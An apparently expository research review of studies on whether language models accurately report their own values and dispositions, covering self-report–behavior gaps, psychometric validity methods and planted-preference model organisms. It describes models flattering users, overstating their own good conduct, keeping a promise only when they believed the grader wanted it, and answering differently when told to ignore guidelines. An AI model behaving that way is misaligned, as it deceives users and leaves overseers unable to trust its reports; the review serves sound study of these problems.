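In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested whether models describe their own behavior accurately. Earlier studies had mostly used personality tests designed for people, so a mismatch might only have meant that human traits describe language models poorly. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about behaviors particular to language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. One item asks whether the model tends to agree with a user's opinion when it actually disagrees.

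The 25 models answered every item 30 times, each in a new conversation. Contreras looked for groups of items whose scores rose and fell together across models, and found five: responsiveness, deference, guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse), boldness and verbosity.

The answers were very consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when the items in a group rank the models similarly, was at least 0.93 for all five factors. Scores from the first 15 runs also correlated at 0.965 or more with scores from the last 15.

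To compare these self-reports with behavior, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to ordinary user requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them on the same five factors, and three AI judges rated them all. Averaged over the factors, the human and AI ratings correlated at 0.51. The models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

A scale can have high reliability and low validity, because its scores can be consistent without measuring what they are meant to measure. If one developer trains a model to describe itself as careful, and another trains a model to describe itself as open-minded, each model will answer all 16 guardedness items to match its description. The scale will then rank the first model as more guarded on every run, even if the second refuses more requests.

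Noisy human ratings could also lower the correlation, but only up to a point. The highest correlation one could expect to observe is

√(reliability of self-reports × reliability of human ratings)

For guardedness, this is √(0.98 × 0.62), or about 0.78. The actual correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

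Verbosity is a partial exception. Self-reported verbosity correlated with human ratings at 0.40, about 71% of the maximum the measurements' reliability allowed. But with only 25 models, the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reports hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). Contreras suggests that caution is a more sensitive subject than length in training, so models learn to describe themselves as careful regardless of how careful they are.

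None of the five factors is a value, so applying the result to values requires assuming that models describe their values no more accurately than their style. The study did not test this assumption. If Contreras's explanation is right, self-reports about honesty or kindness should be at least as unreliable as those about caution, because developers also care a great deal about how an assistant presents itself on those subjects.

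A questionnaire may also put a model into a survey-taking role that it doesn't adopt in conversation. Sixty of the items described a scenario and asked the model to pick the response it would most likely give. Models' rankings on these items were unrelated to their rankings on direct statements about the same tendencies (average correlation −0.07). The weak link between self-reports and behavior may therefore come partly from the format, but anyone who wants to rely on self-reports then has to justify trusting one format over the other.

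The results also depend on the choice of judge. Self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human judges' ratings, so a researcher who used only AI judges would have thought the scale reasonably valid.

### Closer matches between question and behavior

A mismatch between a model's questionnaire answers and its behavior is easier to dismiss when the two tests are only loosely related. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) based both tests on the same statements. The researchers rewrote statements from psychological questionnaires as statements about giving advice, for example that someone who is upset with another person should try to see that person's side. From each statement they generated scenarios in which a user has to choose between an action that fits it and one that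 goes against it. Three people checked every scenario. The researchers then compared how strongly 25 models agreed with the statements and what they advised in the scenarios.

The comparison included only scenarios in which fewer than 70% of human raters preferred the same action, so that a model could not just follow an obvious social norm. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

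This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because it equates the middle of a seven-point scale with 50% of scenarios. A model could sincerely believe that people should usually think before acting and still recommend acting in most scenarios if they were all close calls. The comparisons between models avoid this problem. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice than other models. Even within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement sometimes went with less support for it in the scenarios.

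The study measures advice, and a model might give bold advice to users while acting cautiously itself. Treating the results as evidence about values assumes that what a model recommends reflects what it values. That assumption is fairly modest for the candor example, because the example is itself about advice.

### Knowledge of itself or of assistants in general

Even an accurate self-report may not come from self-knowledge. A model that has learned from text about AI assistants could predict that it will sometimes flatter users, but so could anyone who has read the same text. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, test for this by asking models the same questions about themselves and about AI agents in general.

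The researchers used nine evaluations, covering behaviors such as sycophancy, demographic bias and lying under pressure. They tested six small or mid-sized models, and three frontier models both with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in total. In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers a question correctly and the user then insists on a different answer. The researchers measured how often the model gave in for each academic subject, and asked it to predict these rates. The correlation between predicted and measured rates shows how well the model predicts which subjects it is more likely to give in on. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject.

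| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| Asked about itself, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Asked about AI agents in general, given the same description | +0.16 |
| Asked about itself, given its measured behavior in other situations | +0.19 |
| Asked about itself, given the exact test items | +0.24 |
| Asked about AI agents in general, given the exact test items | +0.28 |
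| Average of what other models predicted about themselves, given the exact test items | +0.35 |
| Average measured behavior of other models | +0.53 |

Seeing the exact items helped about as much when models were asked about AI agents in general as when they were asked about themselves, and the difference was small enough to be chance. The models' answers about themselves also predicted other models' behavior almost as well (0.25) as their own (0.27). Frontier models did not do detectably better, though the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

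Despite the poor results, the models did have distinctive behavior to know about. In the evaluations of whether a customer-service agent follows company policy, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model. When Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that other models' behavior could predict, answers based on the exact items still correlated at 0.12 with what was left, a small sign of something more than general knowledge. They caution that a model could achieve this by reading the items well, without knowing anything about itself.

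This is a serious problem for comparing self-reports from before and after training. If models mostly describe AI assistants in general, the assistant in the candor example would probably say both before and after the fine-tuning that it values honesty. Matching answers would look like continuity whether training had refined or replaced its values.

### The flattering bias

Models consistently give more favorable answers when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. When they were given the exact items, the gap was 9 points. They gave themselves higher estimates on a test of academic knowledge, where a high score is good, so they were not just avoiding high numbers.

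If this bias stayed the same through training, it would cancel out when researchers compared an earlier version with a later one. But training may change it. Suppose an assistant flattered users 60% of the time before fine-tuning but reported a rate of 10%. After fine-tuning, it is more candid, so it flatters them 30% of the time and reports 25%. Researchers relying on these reports would conclude that flattery had increased, even though it had fallen by half.

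### Training a model to know itself

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach models about themselves. They measured how much four models' claims about their own behavior depended on whether claiming a behavior meant answering "yes" or "no", then fine-tuned each model on its own results. All four became better at predicting this effect in their own answers, even for kinds of behavior left out of the training. However, the fine-tuning also changed the effect, so a model could end up partly describing how it answered before the training.

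After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behavior and 0.85 with its new behavior. Llama 3.3 70B's predictions showed the opposite pattern, correlating at 0.74 with its old behavior and 0.93 with its new behavior. Its behavior had changed the most. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to the nine evaluations.

Qwen's predictions resemble an accurate memory of its earlier behavior, but the researchers had measured that behavior and trained the model on the results. A model trained this way can repeat what they already knew about its past, and it gives them no independent way to check those measurements.

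### Asking about the past

A fine-tuned model usually can't recall its earlier values the way a person can, by thinking back to things they did and said. Training adjusts the old weights without keeping a copy of them inside the model, and the model doesn't remember its earlier conversations. Its account of what it used to value has to come from whatever traces remain in the new weights, from text it has seen about earlier versions, or from a guess.

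Training may also have supplied the answer. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the origins of what small models say about their own consciousness. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared about 0.3 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for the pretraining text of the model OLMo 2. In the much smaller set of dialogues used for supervised fine-tuning, it appeared at least 2,400 times per billion. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said it was conscious in 19 of 25.

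Šekrst argues that a model's statement about its own state is evidence of that state only if the word "I" refers to the system producing the statement and the statement depends on the state. A statement that training alone explains fails the second condition, whether it is a claim to be conscious or a denial.

Applying this to values assumes that fine-tuning similarly shapes what models say about their values, which seems likely because developers often choose such statements deliberately. "I always valued honesty" is evidence about the past only if "I" includes the earlier model and that model's values are part of why the later one says it. If the fine-tuning examples showed an assistant claiming to be honest, they could explain the sentence regardless of what the earlier model valued.

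In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned versions of two models and measured how readily each version, and the original it came from, complied with harmful requests. They then asked the fine-tuned versions whether fine-tuning had made them safer or riskier on particular subjects, or left them unchanged.

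In one test, versions of Qwen3-14B answered correctly 12.9% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have been right 64.6% of the time. The researchers then trained an add-on to the network to answer these questions, using the measured changes as the correct answers. Accuracy rose to 72.6% on fine-tuned versions that the add-on had not seen before. When the subjects were new as well, it was 56.3%, compared with a most-common-answer baseline of 48.4%. For the other model, Gemma 3 12B, the add-on hardly beat this type of baseline in the hardest test.

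The add-on could process the original network's output and the change to it as two separate inputs, because the fine-tuning was stored separately from the original weights. A model reflecting on its past would normally lack this advantage. The researchers also had measurements of safety behavior from before and after fine-tuning, which gave them correct answers to train on. To train reports about values in the same way, they would first have to decide from other evidence whether each model's values had been refined or replaced, and the trained reports would then reproduce that decision.

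*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) and *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) both found that models can sometimes report dispositions that researchers planted in them. But those reports describe what recent training added, not what was there before it.

### Asking a saved copy

Developers can avoid hindsight by questioning the earlier model. Šekrst notes that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of models it retires and to interviewing each one about its development and preferences. These interviews record the earlier model's answers before later training can influence them.

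A copy of the model saved before the later training can describe only its own state, so its answers can't show whether the new values grew out of its own. Researchers can describe the new model to it and ask whether it approves. The answer is useful for the endorsement criterion but depends on the description. The copy's account of itself is also likely to be as generic and flattering as any other model's.

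A saved copy of the earlier model would let researchers test the later model's account of its past. They could ask the later model to predict how its earlier version would respond to a set of new requests, then give those requests to the saved copy. For comparison, they could ask the later model to predict its own responses and those of a typical assistant, and ask an unrelated model to predict the earlier version's. If the later model's predictions about its earlier version matched the saved copy's responses best, it would seem to have some information about its past behavior. The test would not show what that behavior reveals about the earlier version's values.

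### Reports as commitments

All these tests treat a self-report as a description or a prediction, but people often use such statements to make commitments. Someone who says "I won't lie to you" is usually making a promise rather than estimating a probability, and if they later lie, the main complaint is that they broke their word. A model that says "I value honesty" may likewise be expressing a standard it holds itself to. On this view, a low correlation between self-reports and behavior shows that models often fall short of their standards, which they can do while still holding them.

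Some of Blandfort and Pawar's results support this reading. Among the answers that changed most, the model tended to respond to "would you" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", and a prediction of exactly zero. When asked the same question about a typical assistant, it gave an estimate, often with an explanation of how training makes assistants behave. In 27% of paired answers to the exact items, the model gave zero for itself and a higher number for AI agents in general. The reverse happened in only 3%.

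These answers are phrased as commitments, but there is no evidence yet that they influence what the model does. The difference between a model's answers about itself and its answers about AI in general did not correspond to how its behavior differed from that of other models. A stated policy that never affects the model's choices is not a value in the sense used here.

Better evidence would come from observing what the model does after making the statement. Researchers could ask the assistant whether it would praise a bad plan, then show it one, and see whether it is more candid than when they skip the question. They would also need a version in which someone else makes the same promise, because a model may just stay consistent with earlier text in the conversation.

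They could also show the assistant a case where it had flattered a user after saying that it wouldn't. If that statement was a prediction, the assistant should admit that it flatters people more than it had thought. If the statement was a commitment, the assistant should keep the standard and correct the advice it gave.

A commitment should also survive some pressure to abandon it. In the promise experiment by Højmark and colleagues, the late checkpoint's promise seems to have had little effect on its behavior unless the model believed that the grader wanted the promise kept.

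Even if an assistant passed all these tests, they would support only what it says about its present values and future conduct. "I always valued honesty" is about the past, and nobody can commit to having valued something. The assistant might say it sincerely, as a way of adopting honesty as its own standard. The sentence would then be evidence of its values after fine-tuning, with no bearing on its earlier ones.

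## What can be concluded when choices, internals and self-reports disagree?

The three observations about the candid assistant conflict. It still flatters grieving users, its representation of user welfare is still present but has less influence, and it reports that it always valued honesty.

The disagreement could be noise. If all three results are rough measurements of one property, better measurement should bring them closer together. Each method could instead be measuring a different property well, in which case the results need not agree. Or what the assistant does, represents and says may be too loosely connected for "what it values" to refer to a single property.

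*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 language-model configurations on the same 5,144 situations in three ways. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote their own. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its pairwise comparisons. The model's own answer was about legal options, safety and regaining control.

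Chetvergov and colleagues turned each model's ratings, choices and written answers into separate profiles over Schwartz's ten basic values. In the 17 configurations with complete data, the median correlation between a model's profiles was .73 for ratings and choices, .50 for choices and written answers, and .43 for ratings and written answers. The models ran with sampling randomness switched off, so repeating the questions would not have closed the gaps. The scoring of the written answers is a likelier source of noise. One automated scorer found no values in nearly half of them, while four others found at least one value in about 97%. The researchers therefore conclude only that their data can't establish that ratings and written answers express the same values, not that they express different ones.

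For 18 configurations, the researchers had too few usable answers to compare ratings with choices, so they recorded the results as missing rather than neutral. Unusable answers were a particular problem in base models, which have had no assistant training. A study that uses a base model as its baseline needs the same care, because a model that can't follow the answer format may seem to have no preferences that training could preserve.

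### What would make a test of refinement valid?

More data can reduce noise but can't show what a test measures. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of what else a valid test needs. These accounts set different requirements for a test of whether training refined a model's values.

The oldest comes from Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They wrote for psychologists who wanted to measure traits such as anxiety, for which there is no accepted standard. They argued that such a trait gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a set of laws that connect it to other traits and to things people can observe. If a test measures proneness to anxiety, its scores should correlate with sweating under threat of failure and with friends' ratings of tenseness,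 but not with social class. Researchers support the test by confirming many such predictions, preferably very different ones.

A test for refinement would need a network of its own. It might include these laws:

- If training refined a model's values, the earlier model should move toward the later one's choices once it learns the relevant facts.
- Considerations that the earlier model acted on should still affect the later model's decisions.
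- Refinement scores should not simply follow how often a model refuses requests or how long its answers are.

People who disagree about these laws cannot validate the test together. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault, while another includes repressed hostility. The same evidence convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. Someone who judges refinement by how much of the values' content carries over would have the same problem with someone who judges it by how the values changed.

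Cronbach and Meehl also doubt that one number can express how valid a test is, but they show how to set limits. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring .40 gives 16%, so at least that much of the test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at .60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, squaring .60 gives a tentative lower limit of 36%, so the share due to creativity lies between 36% and 84%. If a refinement score correlated at .40 with refusal rates, at most 84% of its reliable variance could reflect refinement, provided that refinement is independent of refusal.

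Samuel Messick and Michael Kane moved the question from what a score measures to what people may conclude from it. On this *inferential* account, a developer would have to say how the verdict will be used. If a verdict of "refined" lets the company skip a round of safety tests, someone must defend every step from the score to that decision, including what happens if the verdict is wrong. Freiesleben objects that this account does little to define refinement.

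Denny Borsboom's *causal* account is the strictest. It requires that the property exist and that differences in it cause differences in the test results. Suppose two assistants start with different values and finish training with identical weights. Training may have refined one assistant's values and replaced the other's, yet every test of the finished networks would give the same results for both. On Borsboom's account, a valid test of refinement would therefore have to examine the baseline or the training process as well as the later model.

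Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess a trait such as reasoning or morality beyond behaving in certain ways. Studies of networks' internals might eventually clarify this, but Freiesleben argues that they have mostly explained narrow behaviors such as addition. Borsboom replies that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben grants that they don't prove a cause, but points out that a real cause would produce them, so a test that lacks the expected correlations is suspect on either view.

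Freiesleben's main example is reasoning, and psychologists have a well-supported theory of how reasoning relates to memory and other abilities. Applying the argument to values requires assuming that a comparable theory could exist for them. Schwartz's theory describes which human values tend to go together, but not what should accompany refinement as opposed to replacement.

Without an established theory, a failed prediction is hard to interpret. Suppose researchers expect refined models to describe their past accurately, but the models don't. The test for refinement may be bad, the expectation may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor check of either. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because validation in machine learning is still immature. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found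 recurring problems with phenomena, tasks and scoring that undermine the claims based on them. Copying psychology's practice would be risky too. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack says that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validation, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

Making one kind of evidence the standard, usually behavior, sidesteps the disagreement but doesn't make that evidence any better. Cronbach and Meehl describe psychologists who check a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. Asked about the rating of a patient who seemed easygoing, the psychiatrist explains that the man had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The rating is based on another small sample of behavior and may be no better than the drawing test. A few hundred of the assistant's replies to business plans are also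 just a sample of its behavior.

### Several traits by several methods

Two measures can agree because they share a method, even if they don't measure the same trait. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argue that every test score reflects both the trait the tester cares about and the method used to measure it. To separate the two, researchers need to measure more than one trait by more than one method.

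One of their examples uses data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934. Schoolchildren rated one another on traits such as honesty and courtesy, and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The peer ratings of honesty and courtesy correlated at .74. But peer-rated honesty correlated at only .12 with honesty on the word-association test, slightly less than its correlation of .14 with courtesy on that test. Noise doesn't explain the low correlation between the two honesty measures, because their reliabilities of .80 and .38 would have allowed a correlation of up to √(.80 × .38), or about .55. The children may have been expressing a general opinion of each classmate, whichever trait they were asked to rate.

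Campbell and Fiske look for four things in such data:

1. Different methods of measuring the same trait should give clearly related results.
2. These correlations should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They should also be higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used.

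For the candid assistant, researchers could measure three traits (honesty, care for the user and the wish to please) by three methods (choices, internals and self-reports), giving nine scores for each model. To study training, they would calculate how much each score changed from the baseline and correlate these changes across many training runs. If self-reported honesty and self-reported care always rose together, but neither followed the models' choices, the self-reports would probably show how training had taught the models to present themselves.

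Traits can also move together because training really changes both. When Arora and colleagues trained models toward honesty, the models' language also became more empathetic. A high correlation between honesty and care therefore counts against the tests only if we have reason to expect them to change separately.

The comparison can also suggest that a supposed trait doesn't exist. Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed a 1936 study by R. L. Thorndike of a test of "social intelligence". Three parts of the test, on remembering faces, sense of humor and recognizing mental states, correlated with one another at .23 to .31, no higher than they correlated with a test of general mental alertness. The data therefore did not support social intelligence as a separate trait. When Campbell and Fiske rearranged the same numbers to look for comprehension and vocabulary, each measured with social and with abstract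 content, they found some evidence for both. Similarly, researchers might find good evidence that a model has narrower tendencies, such as objecting to risky plans, but none for a single trait behind them that could be called "what the model values".

What can be concluded depends heavily on how different the methods are. Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different ones as evidence of validity. If one language model answers a questionnaire about honesty and another scores its replies for honesty, the two methods may be more similar than they look, because both models may have learned the same idea of an honest assistant from similar training data.

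Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, recommend giving traits and methods equal standing in the analysis, because a difference between settings or raters may be of interest in itself rather than an error to remove. If an assistant is honest when it gives advice but flattering when it writes essays, a researcher could treat the effect of the setting as interference or as part of what the model values. Marsh and colleagues also warn that the most complete statistical model for separating traits from methods often fails to produce a usable solution, even on artificial data built to fit it.

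### Estimating accuracy without a standard

Doctors often face a version of this problem when they have several imperfect tests for a disease and no certain way to diagnose it. *Latent class analysis* uses the pattern of agreement among the tests to estimate how common the disease is and how accurate each test is.

To apply it here, we assume that every training run either refined a model's values or did not, and that tests of choices, internals and self-reports each give a yes-or-no result. The *prevalence* is the share of runs that refined values. A test's *sensitivity* is its chance of giving a "yes" result when training refined them, and its *specificity* is its chance of giving a "no" result when training did not.

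Three yes-or-no tests can produce eight patterns of answers. The frequencies of the eight patterns add up to 100%, so seven of them are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: one prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. If the tests make their errors independently within each class, the frequency of three "yes" answers is

P(yes, yes, yes) = π × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − Sp₃)

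where π is the prevalence, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. The other patterns have similar equations, and together they can determine all seven unknowns. Speybroeck, Praet and colleagues (2011), in *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence*, set out the count for different numbers of tests.

| Number of tests | Frequencies that can vary | Unknowns if errors are independent | Unknowns if errors may be related |
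|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 31 |

Two tests in one population give three frequencies but leave five unknowns, so many solutions fit the data equally well. Adding a second population with a different prevalence would give six frequencies and six unknowns, but only if the tests were equally accurate in both populations. Speybroeck and colleagues found that this assumption can fail even for malaria, where microscopy was less sensitive in their Vietnamese data than elsewhere.

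An invented example shows how three tests can reveal their own accuracy. Suppose training refined values in 40% of runs. The choice test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the internal test 80%, and the self-report test 70%. Let *a* be a test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. The three tests score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. For any two tests, the frequency with which both answer "yes", minus what chance would produce if they were unrelated, is

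excess agreement = π × (1 − π) × a₁ × a₂

The excess is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.1152 for choices and internals, 0.0768 for choices and self-reports, and 0.0576 for internals and self-reports. Researchers would see only these three figures. Multiplying the two that involve choices and dividing by the third gives 0.1536, which equals π(1 − π) × a₁². The three-way pattern of agreement gives the prevalence, so π(1 − π) is 0.24. Dividing 0.1536 by 0.24 gives 0.64, whose square root, 0.8, is the correct score for the choice test.

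This calculation needs many training runs, because each run gives only one pattern, such as "yes, yes, no". Asking the same model 10,000 more questions only makes that pattern more certain. Even 50 runs would be few. In the example, the pattern in which only the choice test gives "yes" has a frequency of about 5.5%, so it would appear in about three of the 50 runs, but could easily appear in one or five by chance.

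The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the tests' errors are independent. Suppose the fine-tuning examples show an assistant that considers the user's interests and says that it has always done so. Training on them could produce a "yes" on both the choice test and the self-report test, even in runs where a new value had replaced the old one. Both tests would then be wrong, and the analysis would treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Runs that share a base model or a dataset also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs.

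*Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) shows how large an error this can cause. It applies the method to three hearing tests on 666 people whose true condition was known from a reliable test. Latent class analysis estimated the prevalence of hearing impairment at 54%, but the true figure was 42%. Because the tests tended to err on the same people, the analysis also overestimated their accuracy. It suggested counting a person as impaired if at least two of the three tests were positive, but this rule misclassified 42% of people with normal hearing and 30% of those with impaired hearing.

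With three tests, the problem can't be detected from the data, because fitting the independent model already uses all seven frequencies. A fourth test would allow some checks, but Pepe and Janes report that even then researchers usually can't tell one form of dependence from another. Speybroeck and colleagues use expert opinion to supply the missing information. Their experts first put the sensitivity of microscopy between 70% and 100%. The Vietnamese results conflicted with this, so the researchers widened the range to 40% to 100%. Malaria experts can draw on long experience with such tests, but nobody has comparable experience with tests for refinement.

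The analysis also doesn't show which class is which. In the example, the frequencies of all eight patterns, including the 20.52% of runs in which all three tests return "yes", would be the same if training had refined values in 60% of runs and the tests had sensitivities and specificities of 10%, 20% and 30%. This second solution swaps the two classes. Researchers normally reject it by assuming that their tests do better than guessing. That is reasonable for a blood test with a known mechanism, but here it assumes part of what is in question.

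Even if the labels aren't swapped, the two classes might reflect something else, such as whether training made the model more cautious. Pepe and Janes object that the accuracy of a test for a disease is not well defined when doctors haven't defined the disease. Similarly, the accuracy of a test for refinement is not well defined as long as people disagree about which criterion counts.

### Checking for a common factor

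A similar calculation can test whether a single property could underlie three graded measures. Contreras did this for responsiveness, where self-reports correlated at .18 with human ratings and .53 with AI judges' ratings, and the human and AI ratings correlated at .59.

Suppose a single factor explains all three correlations, and call the strength of its connection to each measure a *loading*. The correlation between two measures is then the product of their loadings. Multiplying the two correlations that involve the AI judges and dividing by the third leaves the judges' loading squared:

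.53 × .59 / .18 ≈ 1.74

A squared loading is the share of a measure's variance that the factor explains, so it can't be more than 1. A single factor could therefore account for the correlations only if self-reports and human ratings correlated at about .31 or higher. Self-reports and AI judges seem instead to share something that human raters lack. Contreras checked whether it was the replies' length, formatting or use of exclamation marks. After controlling for these, self-reports and AI judges still correlated at .67, so none of them explains it.

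But the study's 25 models are too few to rule out a single factor. Contreras calculated that the observed .18 is .14 below the minimum, with a 95% confidence interval from .36 below it to .07 above it. Several of the models also come from the same developers and share training data, so they provide less information than 25 unrelated models would.

Responsiveness is a style, so applying the result to values such as honesty or kindness assumes that AI judges and models' self-descriptions also reflect a shared idea of those qualities that differs from people's.

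Passing this check would prove little, because three measures give only three correlations, and a one-factor model has three loadings to fit them. Any set of positive correlations will therefore fit perfectly unless it requires a loading above 1, which is impossible. For example, if all three correlations were .50, one factor would fit perfectly with each squared loading at .50. The factor could still be something irrelevant that affects all three measures.

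### How weights decide a verdict

A developer who needs an answer might combine the evidence into one score. Suppose researchers rate each kind of evidence about the candid assistant from −1 (replacement) to +1 (refinement). They rate its choices −0.4 because it now objects to most of the plans it used to praise. They rate its internals +0.2 because its representation of user welfare remains but has less influence, and they rate its self-report +0.8.

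| Weights (choices, internals, self-report) | Combined score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | +0.20 | Refinement |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | −0.10 | Replacement |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | +0.08 | Refinement |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | −0.10 | Replacement |

All four rows use the same evidence. If choices and internals have equal weight, the verdict is refinement whenever the self-report has more than one-ninth of the total weight. The ratings are also judgments. Someone who rated the change in choices at −0.2 could get a different verdict with the same weights, and would get +0.02 with the weights in the second row.

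Choosing the weights requires some idea of what each measure is for, not just statistics. Weighting measures by consistency would favor self-reports, which Contreras found to be extremely consistent but almost unrelated to how people rated the models' behavior. Weighting them by how well they predict refinement would require knowing which models' values had been refined.

Stability alone doesn't validate a combined score, either. Chetvergov and colleagues built an experimental index that ranks 17 configurations by how consistent their ratings, choices and written answers are. They tried five methods of scoring the written answers, and the methods often disagreed about individual answers. The ranking still hardly changed (correlations of .966 to .988) because every version of the index used the same data on ratings and choices. The researchers warn that publishing the index as a measure of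 "value alignment" would hide the disagreement among scorers and the 18 configurations they could not rank.

### Separate results or a single verdict

Chetvergov and colleagues propose a "measurement card" that lists each result with the number of usable answers behind it, the scorer that produced it and whether it depends on the order of the options. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) likewise argues for reporting distributions instead of single verdicts. One of Johnson's examples is a chart from Anthropic that combines helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into one accuracy score, so readers can't tell which improved.

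Separate results are more useful than a single verdict, such as "mostly refined", when different decisions depend on different evidence. Someone who wants to know whether the assistant will be candid with grieving users should look at its choices in those conversations. A developer who wants to know whether a little more training could bring the flattery back needs to examine the internals and, preferably, try the training. A user deciding whether to trust what the assistant says about itself needs to know how well its past statements have matched its behavior.

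A single verdict is safe when all the evidence points the same way, since any set of positive weights then gives the same answer. It can also be necessary, as when a company must decide whether to repeat its safety tests after fine-tuning. The company can choose a rule before seeing the results, based on how harmful each mistake would be. If wrongly trusting a changed model is much worse than running unnecessary tests, the rule could be to test again unless choices and internals both support refinement, regardless of the self-report. Under this rule, the company would retest the candid assistant, even though equal weights would classify it as refined.

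Cronbach and Meehl require good evidence that a test works before people use it for practical decisions. Until then, its results can only serve as suggestions for other evidence to confirm. A developer could still publish the assistant's combined score, as long as it also reported that the verdict changes when self-reports have a weight below one-ninth.

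## Can models with deliberately planted values supply the missing standard?

Pepe and Janes knew whose hearing was really impaired, so they could show that latent class analysis misjudged three hearing tests. Nobody has a similar collection of training runs with known answers, but researchers can try to build one. They train a disposition, called a *planted value*, into a model and check whether a questionnaire, a choice test or a measurement of the network's internals recovers it. AI researchers call a model altered this way a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

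### Planted preferences and self-reports

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) planted preferences in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 agents, each with one kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. An agent chose whichever option had the higher weighted total. The models trained on 50 choices by each agent and never saw the weights.

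The researchers then compared the weights they had drawn with the weights that best explained the model's new choices on each agent's behalf. These correlated at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the planting had mostly worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and the ones that guided the models' choices was .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini.

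Checking such a report requires only the model's choices, but planting random weights also makes it possible to rule out a lucky guess. A model could correctly report an ordinary preference, such as a liking for high ceilings, just by knowing what most people like. It could not guess random weights, and the original models' reports correlated with the planted models' actual weights at only .10 and −.01.

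Plunkett and colleagues also trained the models to report more accurately. They showed each model the correct weights for 50 agents, tested it on the other 50, and then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. Reports also improved for 100 new agents whose preferences nobody had planted, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging because nobody deliberately planted most of a model's preferences.

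The researchers leave open how the models do this. Training on the choices may have taught the models to state certain weights as well as use them, without examining how they choose. The preferences also belong to fictional characters, so applying the results to values requires assuming that a model can report its own priorities as accurately as it reports Macbeth's preferences among condos. That assumption may not hold, because developers train models much more heavily on how to describe themselves than on how to describe Macbeth.

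### When accurate reports appear

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the experiment on open-weight Qwen3 models and tracked the results during training. Models of every size learned to choose as the characters would, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the new preferences accurately, and they did so later than they learned to make the choices. After 1,000 training steps, the choices of one 32-billion-parameter model correlated with the planted preferences at .82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only .25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were .92 and .83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

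At step 1,000, the model's choices already followed the new preferences closely, but its reports lagged behind. Someone who questioned the model then might have concluded that its old values had survived. Its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout when it could reason before answering, however, and a Gemma model of similar size showed no such lag.

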